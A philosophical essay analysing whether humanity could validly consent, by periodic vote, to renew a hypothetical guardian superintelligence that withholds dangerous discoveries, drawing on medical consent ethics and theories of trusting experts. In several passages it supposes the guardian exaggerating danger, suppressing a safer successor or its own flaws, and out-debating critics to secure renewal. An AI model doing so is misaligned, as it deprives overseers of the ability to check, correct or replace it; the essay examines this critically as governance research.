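# Whether humanity can consent to renew a guardian AI that withholds dangerous knowledge

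## The guardian and the renewal vote

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) with the authority to stop people from developing technologies that could destroy civilisation. Writers on the long-term future have proposed several systems of roughly this kind. The version discussed here also withholds some discoveries, because publishing them would give anyone the means of destruction. Its authority lasts for a fixed term, after which people vote on whether to renew it. The vote is meant to leave the final say with people, but the guardian withholds some of the facts that voters would most want before deciding.

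Whether the vote could still serve its purpose is a question of legitimacy, the moral right to rule. Even if a guardian prevented every catastrophe and everyone obeyed it, it might still have no right to govern. Consent is the most familiar proposed source of that right. To consent is to permit someone to do what would otherwise wrong you. In medicine, for example, consent normally counts only if the person is competent, acts voluntarily and has been told what matters to the decision. Voters under a guardian would fall short on the last condition, because they would have to take the guardian's word for part of what they need to know, with no way to check it. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence.

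### Why anyone would want a guardian

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. More exactly, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably watch and intercept small groups, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation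 as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His main example rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that one could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If Szilard asks his colleagues to stop publishing without saying why, few will agree, and if he explains, he spreads the secret. Suppose he reaches President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics. It cannot explain the ban to the public in any detail. Physics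 departments close, students guess at the reason, some of them work it out, and some of those talk. Scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a guardian could not suppress the discovery just once, because any able student could rediscover it. It would need lasting power over research everywhere. It would also have to ask people to accept that power without telling them the full reason for it, as Roosevelt would have had to.

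Bostrom (2011) named the underlying problem in *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but so can a bare idea. Demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. Drawing attention to known facts can also help an attacker who has too many avenues to search. Concealment can backfire too, because someone who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. So a guardian that hides the contents of a discovery but admits that it exists still gives away some information about it.

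A small case of withheld knowledge was in the news in December 2026. AI companies had privately told the US government about unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The National Security Agency called the threat "significant" and told operators of sensitive networks to move to stronger standards faster. A joint statement by the agency and two other US offices said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat". In Britain, the technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The American statements are compatible, but an outsider has no good way to decide how worried to be. Still, this case is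 much milder than a guardian's would be, because more than one company and more than one government seem to know something about it, so one holder of the secret could contradict another. The secret should also lose most of its danger once everyone has moved to stronger encryption, which Britain aims to finish by 2035.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, considered building a guardian on purpose and listed what it would have to do. His AI Nanny would be mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command of a very large force of robots. Among its programmed goals are:

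- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to block technologies that would endanger its ability to meet its other goals;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods;
- a strong inhibition against acts whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose, "if they knew about the action in advance";
- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals, along with a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread them.

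Goertzel argues from five premises. First, nobody can practicably halt technological progress. Second, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less money and skill. Third, human institutions become less able to monitor all of this progress. Fourth, a nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good Singularity, the usual name for runaway growth in machine intelligence. Fifth, a permanent or very long brake on new technology would be undesirable. This last premise is a value judgement, and it explains why the nanny, which is meant to gain time, has a time limit. His follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that holds off the Singularity permanently.

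This design gives nobody a vote once the nanny is running. The clause about what people would oppose "if they knew" is the closest it comes to one. The clause relies on a kind of hypothetical consent, meaning agreement that people would give under better conditions, whether or not they have given it. But the nanny itself would have to estimate what people would say, and nobody could check the estimate by asking them if describing the act would reveal the danger. The threshold also favours the nanny, because only opposition from a strong majority counts. An act that 55 per cent of people would reject would presumably go ahead.

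Goertzel's nanny would hand over to another machine after 200 years, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. His replies to objections show the drawbacks of such a long term with no decision along the way. If someone notices a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake, his entire reply is "Oops." If researchers learn after 20 years how to build a reliably friendly superintelligence, everyone waits another 180, and he recommends patience. If the 200 years pass with the hard problems unsolved, he says one possibility is to launch the nanny again "for a couple hundred more years", but he does not say who would decide.

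### Adding a term and a fresh decision

A shorter term ending in a decision would partly answer these objections. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for such terms in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He worries that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could make commitments binding indefinitely. He therefore wants every major new law or institution to carry a reauthorisation clause, under which people must approve it again after a set period. His example is 20 years, close to the 19 that Thomas Jefferson gave as the natural life of a law. The period could also be measured in computation, so that a law would end after machines had done a certain amount of it. The choice of measure might matter a good deal for a guardian,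 since a superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking between two votes 20 years apart.

MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global communications satellite network. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964 the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. In return for getting such favourable terms quickly, the United States agreed to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and began transferring management away from COMSAT. So a dominant party can accept a time limit in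 advance and then give up power when it arrives. However, Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions, technical data and information, so they could examine the system whose control they were renegotiating.

Forethought has since applied the idea to AGI. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, and recommends an interim arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets the deadline at five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. The argument for waiting is that people will design a much better world government after more thought and with AI's help.

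This reasoning assumes that whoever decides at the end of the term will know more than whoever decided at the start. This is only partly true under a guardian that withholds knowledge. Voters would have gained valuable experience from living under it for a whole term, but it would probably also be withholding more relevant facts from them than when the term began.

The closest proposal to an elected guardian is a comment in an online discussion of *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), an essay on whether a person who seized the world with AI would rule worse than an AI that seized it. The commenter imagined an AI guardian as a branch of a new world government, with a "term of office" and a sunset clause (a rule that ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it). At the end of the term, humanity could re-evaluate the guardian, elect a different model or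 discontinue the system. The comment is only a few sentences long and does not address the problem of secret knowledge.

### The twenty-year guardian

None of these proposals has all the parts, so this section uses an invented example, the twenty-year guardian. Its mandate to prevent catastrophic technologies expires every 20 years unless a worldwide majority renews it. Over Goertzel's 200 years, people would have nine chances to end the mandate before the final date. The guardian publishes the number and kinds of findings it withholds, but not their contents. At the first renewal, its list might show 140 findings: 90 in biology, 30 in chemistry and 20 in computing.

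The worldwide majority is a simplification. Forethought advises against one person, one vote for an AGI project, because a country that can multiply its population quickly, for instance with digital citizens, could take power that way. If Bostrom is right about attention hazards, the list could also help attackers, since 90 entries under biology would show them where to look. Finer categories would give both voters and attackers more information.

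A voter at the twenty-year mark has to judge three things:

- whether the danger is still real;
- whether the guardian has kept to its mandate;
- whether an alternative would now do better.

Voters cannot judge most of the danger while the knowledge is withheld. Bostrom points out that vulnerabilities can close as well as open, for example when affordable protection becomes available. If new medicines had made most of the 90 biological findings harmless by year 20, the guardian might know this, but the voters would not. The total of 140 findings doesn't help them much either, because one finding on the scale of easy nukes could justify a great deal of control, while 140 marginal ones might justify very little.

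People can see which laboratories the guardian has closed and whether it has used force or interfered with the press, but not whether each withheld finding belongs on the list. This could go wrong even without malice. Under Goertzel's wording, the guardian has a duty to block whatever endangers its other goals, which would include an invention that threatens only the guardian. The published count of withheld findings would not distinguish that invention from a recipe for a plague.

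The public could debate alternatives to a large extent, but it may lack the knowledge to judge some of them. Suppose reformers want to replace the guardian's control of biology with one of Bostrom's more targeted measures, under which a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA to order and the public cannot buy the machines. The plan could work if every dangerous finding in biology depends on made-to-order DNA. If even one of the 90 does not, the plan would not guard against it, and only the guardian is in a position to know. The best alternative might even be on the list of withheld findings, because a design for a safer successor would probably contain a lot of knowledge about how to build superintelligence, which a guardian would have an obvious reason to withhold.

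Despite the secrecy, voters can still judge how much surveillance they will accept and how much risk they would take to be rid of it, because that depends on their values. They don't need anyone's findings to know what they value, although they do need some idea of how large the risk is.

### Withheld, incomprehensible, and already agreed to

A superintelligence would presumably have some knowledge that people could not understand and some that they could understand but that it withholds as dangerous. A proof too long for any human to follow is of the first kind, though good summaries might help people understand parts of it. Easy nukes are of the second kind. Anyone could understand how to use the glass, the metal and the battery, so a clearer explanation would only increase the danger. Forethought suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers so that they can protect the democratic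 distribution of power, but the advisers could not safely explain such findings to citizens either. An adviser without access to the findings cannot assess them, and an adviser with access is a second holder of the secret, whose word the citizen again cannot check.

Renewing a guardian also differs from founding one. At the founding, scientists outside the system can still dispute much of the case for it, and voters can compare the proposal with the world they live in. Twenty years later, the guardian holds evidence that nobody else has. Voting against it would not bring back the old world either, since people would have relied on the guardian for a generation and there might be 140 dangerous discoveries that someone could make again. With a voting age of 18, nobody under 38 at the first renewal, or under 58 at the second, could have voted at the founding. People below those ages did not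 agree to the founding, however well informed the majority was. If the guardian's authority over them rests on their own votes, they cast those votes after the withholding had begun.

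## Whether people can consent to what they are not told

Medical ethics has an unusually detailed account of what makes consent count, because doctors do things to people that would be assault without permission. The usual analysis owes most to the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. It has five parts:

- competence: the person is able to make the decision;
- disclosure: whoever asks for consent tells them the relevant facts;
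- understanding: they grasp those facts;
- voluntariness: nobody else controls the decision;
- authorisation: they actually give permission, for example by signing a form.

When a guardian AI withholds knowledge, voters remain as competent as before, and they still authorise something when they vote. But disclosure is incomplete by design, so their understanding is incomplete too.

The effect on voluntariness is harder to judge. Suppose people vote to renew because they believe the alternative is a plague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses similar "no choice" situations. Someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber has not consented, but a very sick patient who takes an unpleasant drug to stay alive has, although both choose between a bad option and death. One explanation is that the robber unfairly takes away the victim's options, while the doctor takes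 away none. If that is right, a frightened majority could renew the guardian voluntarily as long as the guardian had not caused the danger. If the guardian had suppressed a safe alternative to stay in power, it would be more like the robber. Voters could not tell which situation they were in, because a suppressed alternative would be among the withheld findings.

Beauchamp and Childress base the need for consent on autonomy, which they describe as acting freely on a plan of one's own. This leads to a demanding standard of understanding. According to Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* (2021), Faden and Beauchamp think people must understand everything about a proposal that they would consider relevant to their decision. They need not understand every fact, since few patients care about the history of their disease. But nearly any voter would consider it relevant whether the 90 biological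 findings on the twenty-year guardian's list were still dangerous. By this standard, a vote to renew cannot be informed consent.

### What trial participants understand

A lot of medical research would fail the same test. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of people who had joined trials or had enrolled their children. The studies used questionnaires or interviews to find out what participants had understood. The pooled results included:

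| What participants had to understand | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The use of a placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Only 54.9 per cent could name at least one risk, and understanding had not improved over 30 years. These figures are rough because the groups ranged from 8 people to 1,789 and their results varied widely. Some researchers questioned people immediately after they consented and others waited years, so some people may have forgotten what they once understood. A newer review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also describes patients' understanding as limited.

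The mistakes can be serious. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in trials, in which 29 per cent wrongly agreed that the treatment under study was already proven the best for their cancer. Another 40 per cent were unsure. Almost two thirds did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

So if valid consent requires full understanding, many trials have gone ahead without valid consent, and hardly anyone has called for them to stop. A defender of the guardian might say that its voters would be no worse informed than these patients. They may know as much, but a patient who has misunderstood a risk can ask her doctor to explain it, whereas voters can't get the guardian to explain the dangers it withholds.

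### How much understanding consent needs

Some philosophers reject the demanding view. Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that it mistakes an ideal for a minimum, makes researchers solely responsible for whether participants understand, and would force many ethical studies to end. As Bromwich (2014) explains in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, Sreenivasan holds that understanding matters because it lets people protect their own interests. He considers trials that an ethics committee has approved, that are past the first phase of human testing, and whose benefits to the participant outweigh the risks even without counting benefits to others. Joining such a trial is in a patient's medical interest whether or not she understands the odds, so he concludes that her consent is valid either way.

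Sreenivasan's argument could be extended to ignorant voters who renew a guardian that really does protect them, but it depends on a reliable independent judgement that the trial is good for the participant, and nobody outside the guardian has the evidence to make that judgement about the guardian. Bromwich also objects that very few trials qualify, because research usually adds blood tests, scans or biopsies that carry some risk and do nothing for the patient. The guardian would have drawbacks too, such as surveillance and closed laboratories, so voters would need to know whether the benefits were large enough to justify them.

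Sreenivasan also thinks that in such trials uninformed consent deserves the same treatment as uninformed refusal. Bromwich disagrees because consent permits others to do something that would otherwise violate a person's rights, while refusal leaves those rights as they were. A patient who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has wronged her. This is a reason for the guardian's mandate to expire by default, as under a sunset clause, because people need less information to withhold a power than to grant it. The parallel is imperfect because a patient's refusal mostly affects the patient, whereas a vote against renewal could expose everyone, including those who wanted to keep the guardian, to the dangers it had been holding back.

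In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that consent is about autonomy, because consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as bold and independent ones. She thinks the procedures matter because they give people reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them. Complete information is impossible, since one can always describe a treatment in more detail, and long forms can leave patients more confused. She would give people a limited amount of accurate information and easy ways to get more and to withdraw. A patient who chooses to read only the first leaflet is not deceived, because she could have asked for more.

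This standard requires less of voters, but the guardian still doesn't meet it. A voter can learn how many findings there are and how many concern biology, but the guardian refuses to tell her what they are. O'Neill's patient can ask further questions to check that the first answers were honest. The voter can't do this for the content of the findings, where she most needs to.

### A risk nobody knows and a risk somebody hides

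Millum and Bromwich separate what a researcher must disclose from what a participant must understand. They argue mainly by comparing two versions of a trial of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first version, the researcher knows only about A and B, so she explains those and adds that there may be unknown risks. The participant understands and agrees. In the second version, the researcher also knows about C but gives the same explanation, and the participant agrees again.

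The consent seems valid in the first version and invalid in the second, yet the participant knows the same things in both, so his understanding cannot account for the difference. Millum and Bromwich attribute it to the researcher's conduct, because by hiding C she controls what he gets to consider and so takes over part of his decision. If the risk would have changed his mind, his consent is invalid even when she keeps quiet to avoid worrying him.

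They conclude that a researcher has to disclose information when she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. The participant has to understand much less: that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting.

Most voters could probably meet this requirement for understanding. They would know that they were voting on the guardian, how to vote, and that a yes would let it keep governing and withholding knowledge. The disclosure requirement is more of a problem, and it affects the founding and the renewals differently. At the founding, nobody knows what dangerous discoveries lie ahead, which resembles the version of the trial in which nobody knows about C. By the first renewal, the guardian knows about 140 of them.

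But the guardian, unlike the researcher who hides C, admits that it is withholding something. Suppose the researcher had told the participant that the drug had another serious risk that she would not name. He would no longer expect to hear about it. If the last of the three conditions depended only on what he actually expected, she would have no duty to disclose the risk, and anyone could escape the duty by announcing in advance that they would not fulfil it. So what a participant can "reasonably expect" presumably means something like what he is entitled to expect, and the secrecy needs a justification beyond the announcement.

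The condition about relevance helps the guardian somewhat more. No voter needs a pathogen's genetic sequence to decide how to vote. Voters would find it more useful to know how many people the pathogen could kill and whether a vaccine exists, and the guardian could often disclose this without explaining how to make the pathogen. However, some relevant facts are themselves information hazards, such as the lack of any defence against a particular family of viruses.

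People can give valid consent and still decide badly. Millum and Bromwich think that researchers have a separate, weaker duty to help people decide well, and that this duty grows with the stakes. In their example, Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. He may understand enough to give valid consent, but it would still seem wrong to operate on him. The stakes of a renewal vote are far higher, so the guardian would also have a strong duty to help people decide well.

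### Agreeing not to know

People sometimes agree to a rule under which others will withhold certain things from them. This is second-order consent, and medicine relies on it every day. In a double-blind drug trial, participants are randomly assigned the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor the researchers who deal with them know who got which. In many large trials, an independent monitoring committee sees each group's results as they come in and can halt the trial, usually by advising the sponsor, if one group is doing much worse than the other. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) point out in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* that blinding withholds information from participants without lying to them, because they know from the start that they will get either the drug or a placebo.

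A participant in such a trial gives up only one fact, with two possible values. Even so, according to Nguyen and colleagues' figures, only about half of participants understand placebos or randomisation, the two features that keep that fact secret. Voters might not understand a guardian's secrecy rule any better. If 52 per cent of voters understood the rule, and a renewal passed with 60 per cent of the vote, only about 31 per cent of voters would have knowingly agreed to the secrecy, assuming that supporters and opponents understood it equally well.

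Research on the placebo effect sometimes goes further and requires lying to participants. In one design, researchers tell some people that they are getting a drug but give them a placebo, and tell others that they are getting a placebo but give them the drug, to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of expecting it. Miller and colleagues propose to reconcile such studies with consent through "authorised deception". Under this approach, researchers state in the consent form that they have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that this is necessary for valid results, and that they will explain everything at the end. They also state that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately.

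That last assurance greatly limits the deception. Researchers may mislead people about what is in the pill, but not about how likely it is to hurt them. The twenty-year guardian withholds information about the risks and benefits themselves, including how great the dangers are and how much protection it provides.

Miller and colleagues are also wary of deception by anyone who already has a duty to care for the person deceived. They describe a pain experiment on 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome. The researchers said they were testing four drugs, but two were placebos and the other two were forms of a single drug. The doctor who carried out the study was also the women's regular doctor at the clinic. Miller and colleagues think it is difficult, if not impossible, for someone in both roles to avoid violating medical ethics, and they suggest using another doctor. The guardian similarly both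 protects people and withholds information from them, and it cannot hand over either role without giving up part of its design.

Researchers have tested whether people will agree to secrecy when asked openly. Boter, van Delden and colleagues (2003), in *Modified informed consent procedure*, suggested asking trial participants to accept that they would learn some of the information only later. The proposal was for trials in which patients can tell which treatment they are getting and the results depend on their own reports, so full information could bias their answers. Dennis (2003), in *an imperfect compromise*, replied that telling patients that a research question was being kept secret would probably reduce enrolment. Miller and colleagues report that when Boter, van Delden and colleagues (2004) tried the method in *Patients' evaluation of informed consent to postponed information*, it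 had no substantial effect on enrolment. Miller and colleagues add that if people did stay away, it would show that they did not want researchers to deceive them, which would cast doubt on deceiving them without asking.

People may accept deception in principle without agreeing on a particular scheme. In the interviews reported in *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, only one person, a psychiatrist, thought deception in research intrinsically wrong, but none of the proposed designs had consensus support. Researchers can still run a trial despite such disagreement because people who dislike the design can decline to join, whereas people who dislike the secrecy rule remain subject to it if they lose a renewal vote.

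Patients can also waive information that a doctor is ready to give them. Someone might ask her doctor to spare her the details and make the decision, unless she says otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such a waiver as fairly easy to accept because she can take it back. Bioethicists are much less comfortable with patients authorizing whatever the doctor thinks best. Some rights may be impossible to waive, such as the right not to become a slave and perhaps the right not to enter a trial that one cannot leave. Doctors sometimes withhold facts without a waiver when they reasonably believe the truth would harm the patient, but even then they are not allowed to lie outright.

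A voter cannot take back her waiver as a patient can. If she decides after five years that she wants to know the findings, the guardian will refuse for the same reason it withheld them. She and her fellow voters can withdraw only the mandate.

### Testing the twenty-year guardian

Agreements not to know seem acceptable in medicine largely because of five conditions:

- people know roughly what kind of thing is hidden from them;
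- they know how badly things could go;
- an independent party sees what they cannot;
- they can leave;
- they learn the truth at the end.

The published list of 140 findings in three fields gives voters some idea of how much the guardian withholds. But in a trial, a written plan settles in advance which facts stay hidden, while the guardian decides case by case what is too dangerous to share. A founding law could narrow its discretion, for example by allowing it to withhold only instructions that would let a small group kill at least a million people. This would be a real improvement, although only the guardian could tell whether a finding met the test.

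The worst case is much harder to limit. A trial's consent form lists the serious known risks, and someone who declines loses only the chance to take part, as O'Neill points out. A voter has no comparably safe option. Voting to renew may extend the rule of a guardian that has gone wrong, while after a vote against, someone may rediscover one of the 140 findings and use it. Either outcome could be as bad as the end of civilisation.

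A guardian AI has no equivalent of the monitoring committee, because it is by definition the only holder of the withheld knowledge. Democracies often appoint people to inspect military secrets on the public's behalf. A guardian's founders could try something similar, but the guardian would then no longer be the only holder.

A trial participant can leave at any time without asking the other participants, but someone who objects to the guardian may have to wait almost 20 years and then persuade half the world to agree.

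Disclosure at the end is possible for some findings. Suppose that by the second renewal new medicines had made 40 of the 90 biological findings harmless. The guardian could publish those 40, and scientists could check whether they had been as dangerous as it claimed. If 38 of them had been, voters would have some reason to trust it about the rest. If only 10 had been, they would have good reason to vote it out. But other findings, such as a recipe for easy nukes, might never become safe to publish. Miller and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on explanations after the fact, comparing them to restitution for a crime, which does not cancel the violation of the victim's rights.

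So the guardian partly meets the conditions on scope and later disclosure, gives people only a slow and collective way to leave, and fails the conditions on the worst case and the independent party. Arrangements in medicine do not always meet every condition either. US research rules exempt some harmless studies from their usual requirements, and Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* lists playing an online game and solving puzzles under noisy conditions as examples. If such a study involves deception, it is exempt only when participants have agreed beforehand that the researchers will mislead them or keep them unaware of the study's nature or purpose. SACHRP, an official advisory committee, explained in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that ethics review would add little in these cases, because the risk is low and the prior agreement respects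 people's autonomy. Much more could go wrong with the guardian, so it does need independent scrutiny.

### Whether medicine is the right comparison

One might object that medical standards of consent are too strict for a vote. O'Neill herself thinks informed consent is useless for choosing public health policies, since a town cannot adjust the purity of its water to suit each resident. Governments also change traffic rules without each citizen's informed consent, even though the changes greatly affect how many people die. A guardian is a public policy too, because it could not stop a pandemic only for the people who had signed up.

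The objection is a good one, but it also limits how the guardian's defenders can justify its rule. If informed consent is the wrong standard because a policy has to cover everyone alike, then consent cannot entitle the guardian to rule people who voted against it or were too young to vote. Its right to govern them would have to come from something else, such as the fairness of the procedure or the good the guardian does.

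The medical cases would still be relevant to how much secrecy a vote can approve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the need for strict consent standards grows when an intervention is riskier, has more impact or is more controversial, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. All of these conditions would apply strongly to a guardian. Outside experts can also examine the evidence for water standards and traffic rules and tell the public if it is poor, but they cannot do this for the guardian's secrets.

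### Findings made after the waiver

Even if the founding generation validly agreed that the guardian could withhold dangerous discoveries, their consent may not cover a discovery made 30 years later. O'Neill points out that consenting to something under one description does not automatically mean consenting to it under another, even when the second description follows logically from the first. Her example is Alder Hey, a British hospital where some parents consented to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and the hospital removed organs. Organs consist of tissue, but the parents objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs, and O'Neill thinks that as a matter of logic they were right.

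Taken strictly, this would rule out any general permission, which goes too far. Since 2018, US rules have allowed people who give blood for one trial to authorise its use in any future trial. Donors can agree to this without foreseeing every study. Millum and Bromwich sensibly suggest that a permission covers only what both sides would ordinarily take it to mean. A patient who lets a nurse draw blood has agreed to a needle in the arm and a small sample, but not to the nurse taking two pints.

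By this test, the founders' waiver would cover a good deal. If the founding debate was about plagues and easily made bombs, then a new recipe for a plague is the sort of thing people had in mind, even if nobody could have described it at the time. The waiver would probably not cover proof of an error in the guardian's own goals. The guardian might sincerely consider such a proof dangerous, because an attacker could use it to disable the guardian, but few founders would have thought they were agreeing to have it withheld. A design for a safer successor is a less clear case, since publishing it might be dangerous but voters would want to know about it more than anything else before renewing.

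Each renewal extends the waiver by another 20 years and might also widen its scope. Imagine that at year 40 the list has grown to 400 findings, of which 60 come under a new heading, "methods of persuasion". People vote only on whether the mandate should continue, and 60 per cent vote yes. The guardian could argue that people saw the new heading and accepted it, even though 70 per cent might have rejected that category in a separate vote. A voter who fears plagues more than she dislikes secrecy about persuasion has to accept secrecy about both.

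Voting separately on new categories would solve much of this. People could keep the guardian's authority over pathogens while refusing to extend it to persuasion, and the guardian would then have to publish the 60 findings or ask for a narrower permission. This would not work for a category whose name would itself reveal the danger, because nobody could put it on a ballot. The guardian could withhold findings in such a category only under a permission that people had already given, and it alone would decide whether that permission was wide enough.

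## What the guardian's record can show

If the guardian alone decides how wide its permission is, voters have to trust its judgement. That can be reasonable, since people rely every day on experts they cannot check. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), arguing that a layperson may lack the evidence for a claim and still have good reason to believe that an expert has it. If she tried to work everything out herself, most of her beliefs would have weaker support, so Hardwig thinks it is sometimes more rational not to think for oneself. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

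Hardwig calls this kind of trust blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that it need not be, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons can have her own reasons to think they are good. The question is whether voters under a guardian would have any such reasons.

### Judging the only expert

Goldman imagines a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that she might use:

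- the arguments that each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what people who can judge expertise think of the two, including their formal credentials;
- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's track record.

The guardian has no rival who knows the same things, and this weakens most of the list.

Goldman does not expect novices to follow technical arguments, so he suggests they notice who answers whose objections. He thinks an expert who rebuts every point while her opponent rebuts none probably knows more. In a televised debate before the first renewal, the guardian might face a retired biologist who thinks it has exaggerated the 90 biological findings. It could answer everything she said, but she could not rebut evidence she had never seen, so she would lose badly whether or not she was right. Goldman also warns that skilled debaters can seem better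 informed than they are, and a superintelligence would presumably be the most skilled debater ever. Explanations can win unearned trust too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the mere presence of an explanation made people trust an AI system, even when the explanation was random and unrelated to the system's answer.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to say that a danger exists when it does as when it doesn't. If she says it exists, a listener who was 50 per cent confident of the danger should become 80 per cent confident. A second expert, equally reliable and fully independent, would raise this to about 94 per cent by agreeing. But if the second expert is just as likely to repeat the first one's mistakes as her correct answers,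 the listener should stay at 80 per cent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Agreement from a thousand copies of the guardian would likewise add nothing to the testimony of one, and neither would agreement from a human committee that had learned everything it knew from the guardian. Agreement from inspectors would be further evidence if they could examine the findings for themselves.

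Credentials also depend on other experts, because whoever awards them has to know the field. Before the founding, the guardian's developers could test it on problems whose answers people could check, which would give it a credential of sorts. That credential would be 20 years old at the first renewal, and nobody could repeat the tests in fields where the guardian had gone beyond published science.

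Goldman thinks an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The guardian could have a similar conflict of interest without wanting power for its own sake. If its goal is to prevent catastrophes, losing the vote would stop it from pursuing that goal, so it has a reason to make the danger sound serious. Voters can allow for this by discounting its word, but they cannot turn to a less biased expert as Goldman's novice does.

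The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers more practical tests in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), with climate science as her main case. She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge scientists by their expertise, their honesty, their willingness to answer to others who could correct them, and whether they have reached a consensus. Her warning signs include conflicts of interest, past misleading statements, avoiding peer review, and repeating refuted claims without answering the refutations. Voters could apply some of these tests to the guardian. They would notice, for example, if it regularly misquoted its critics. But a guardian that withholds its evidence avoids peer review by design. It may have an excellent reason, but voters still don't learn what reviewers would have found.

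That leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Some claims that only experts can judge today are easy for anyone to judge later. His example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Few people can confirm the prediction now, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. A novice who knows no astronomy can still work out that an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't.

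The guardian's most important claim is that there would have been a catastrophe without it. This is harder to test than a prediction of an eclipse, because nobody will ever see the same 20 years without the guardian.

### Twenty quiet years

Suppose that the first term ends and nothing terrible has happened. A voter wants to know how far this should change her mind. She began by giving equal chances to two possibilities: either the danger was real and the guardian was effective, or there was no danger at all. Even an effective guardian might occasionally fail, so she gives a quiet term a probability of 0.99 if the danger was real. If there was no danger, the probability is 1. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives her new probability that the danger was real:

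(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.497

Her estimate falls from 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent. After five quiet terms, or a century, she replaces 0.99 with 0.99⁵ (about 0.951) and gets 48.7 per cent. The quiet is very weak evidence against the guardian, because a catastrophe was possible only if the danger was real.

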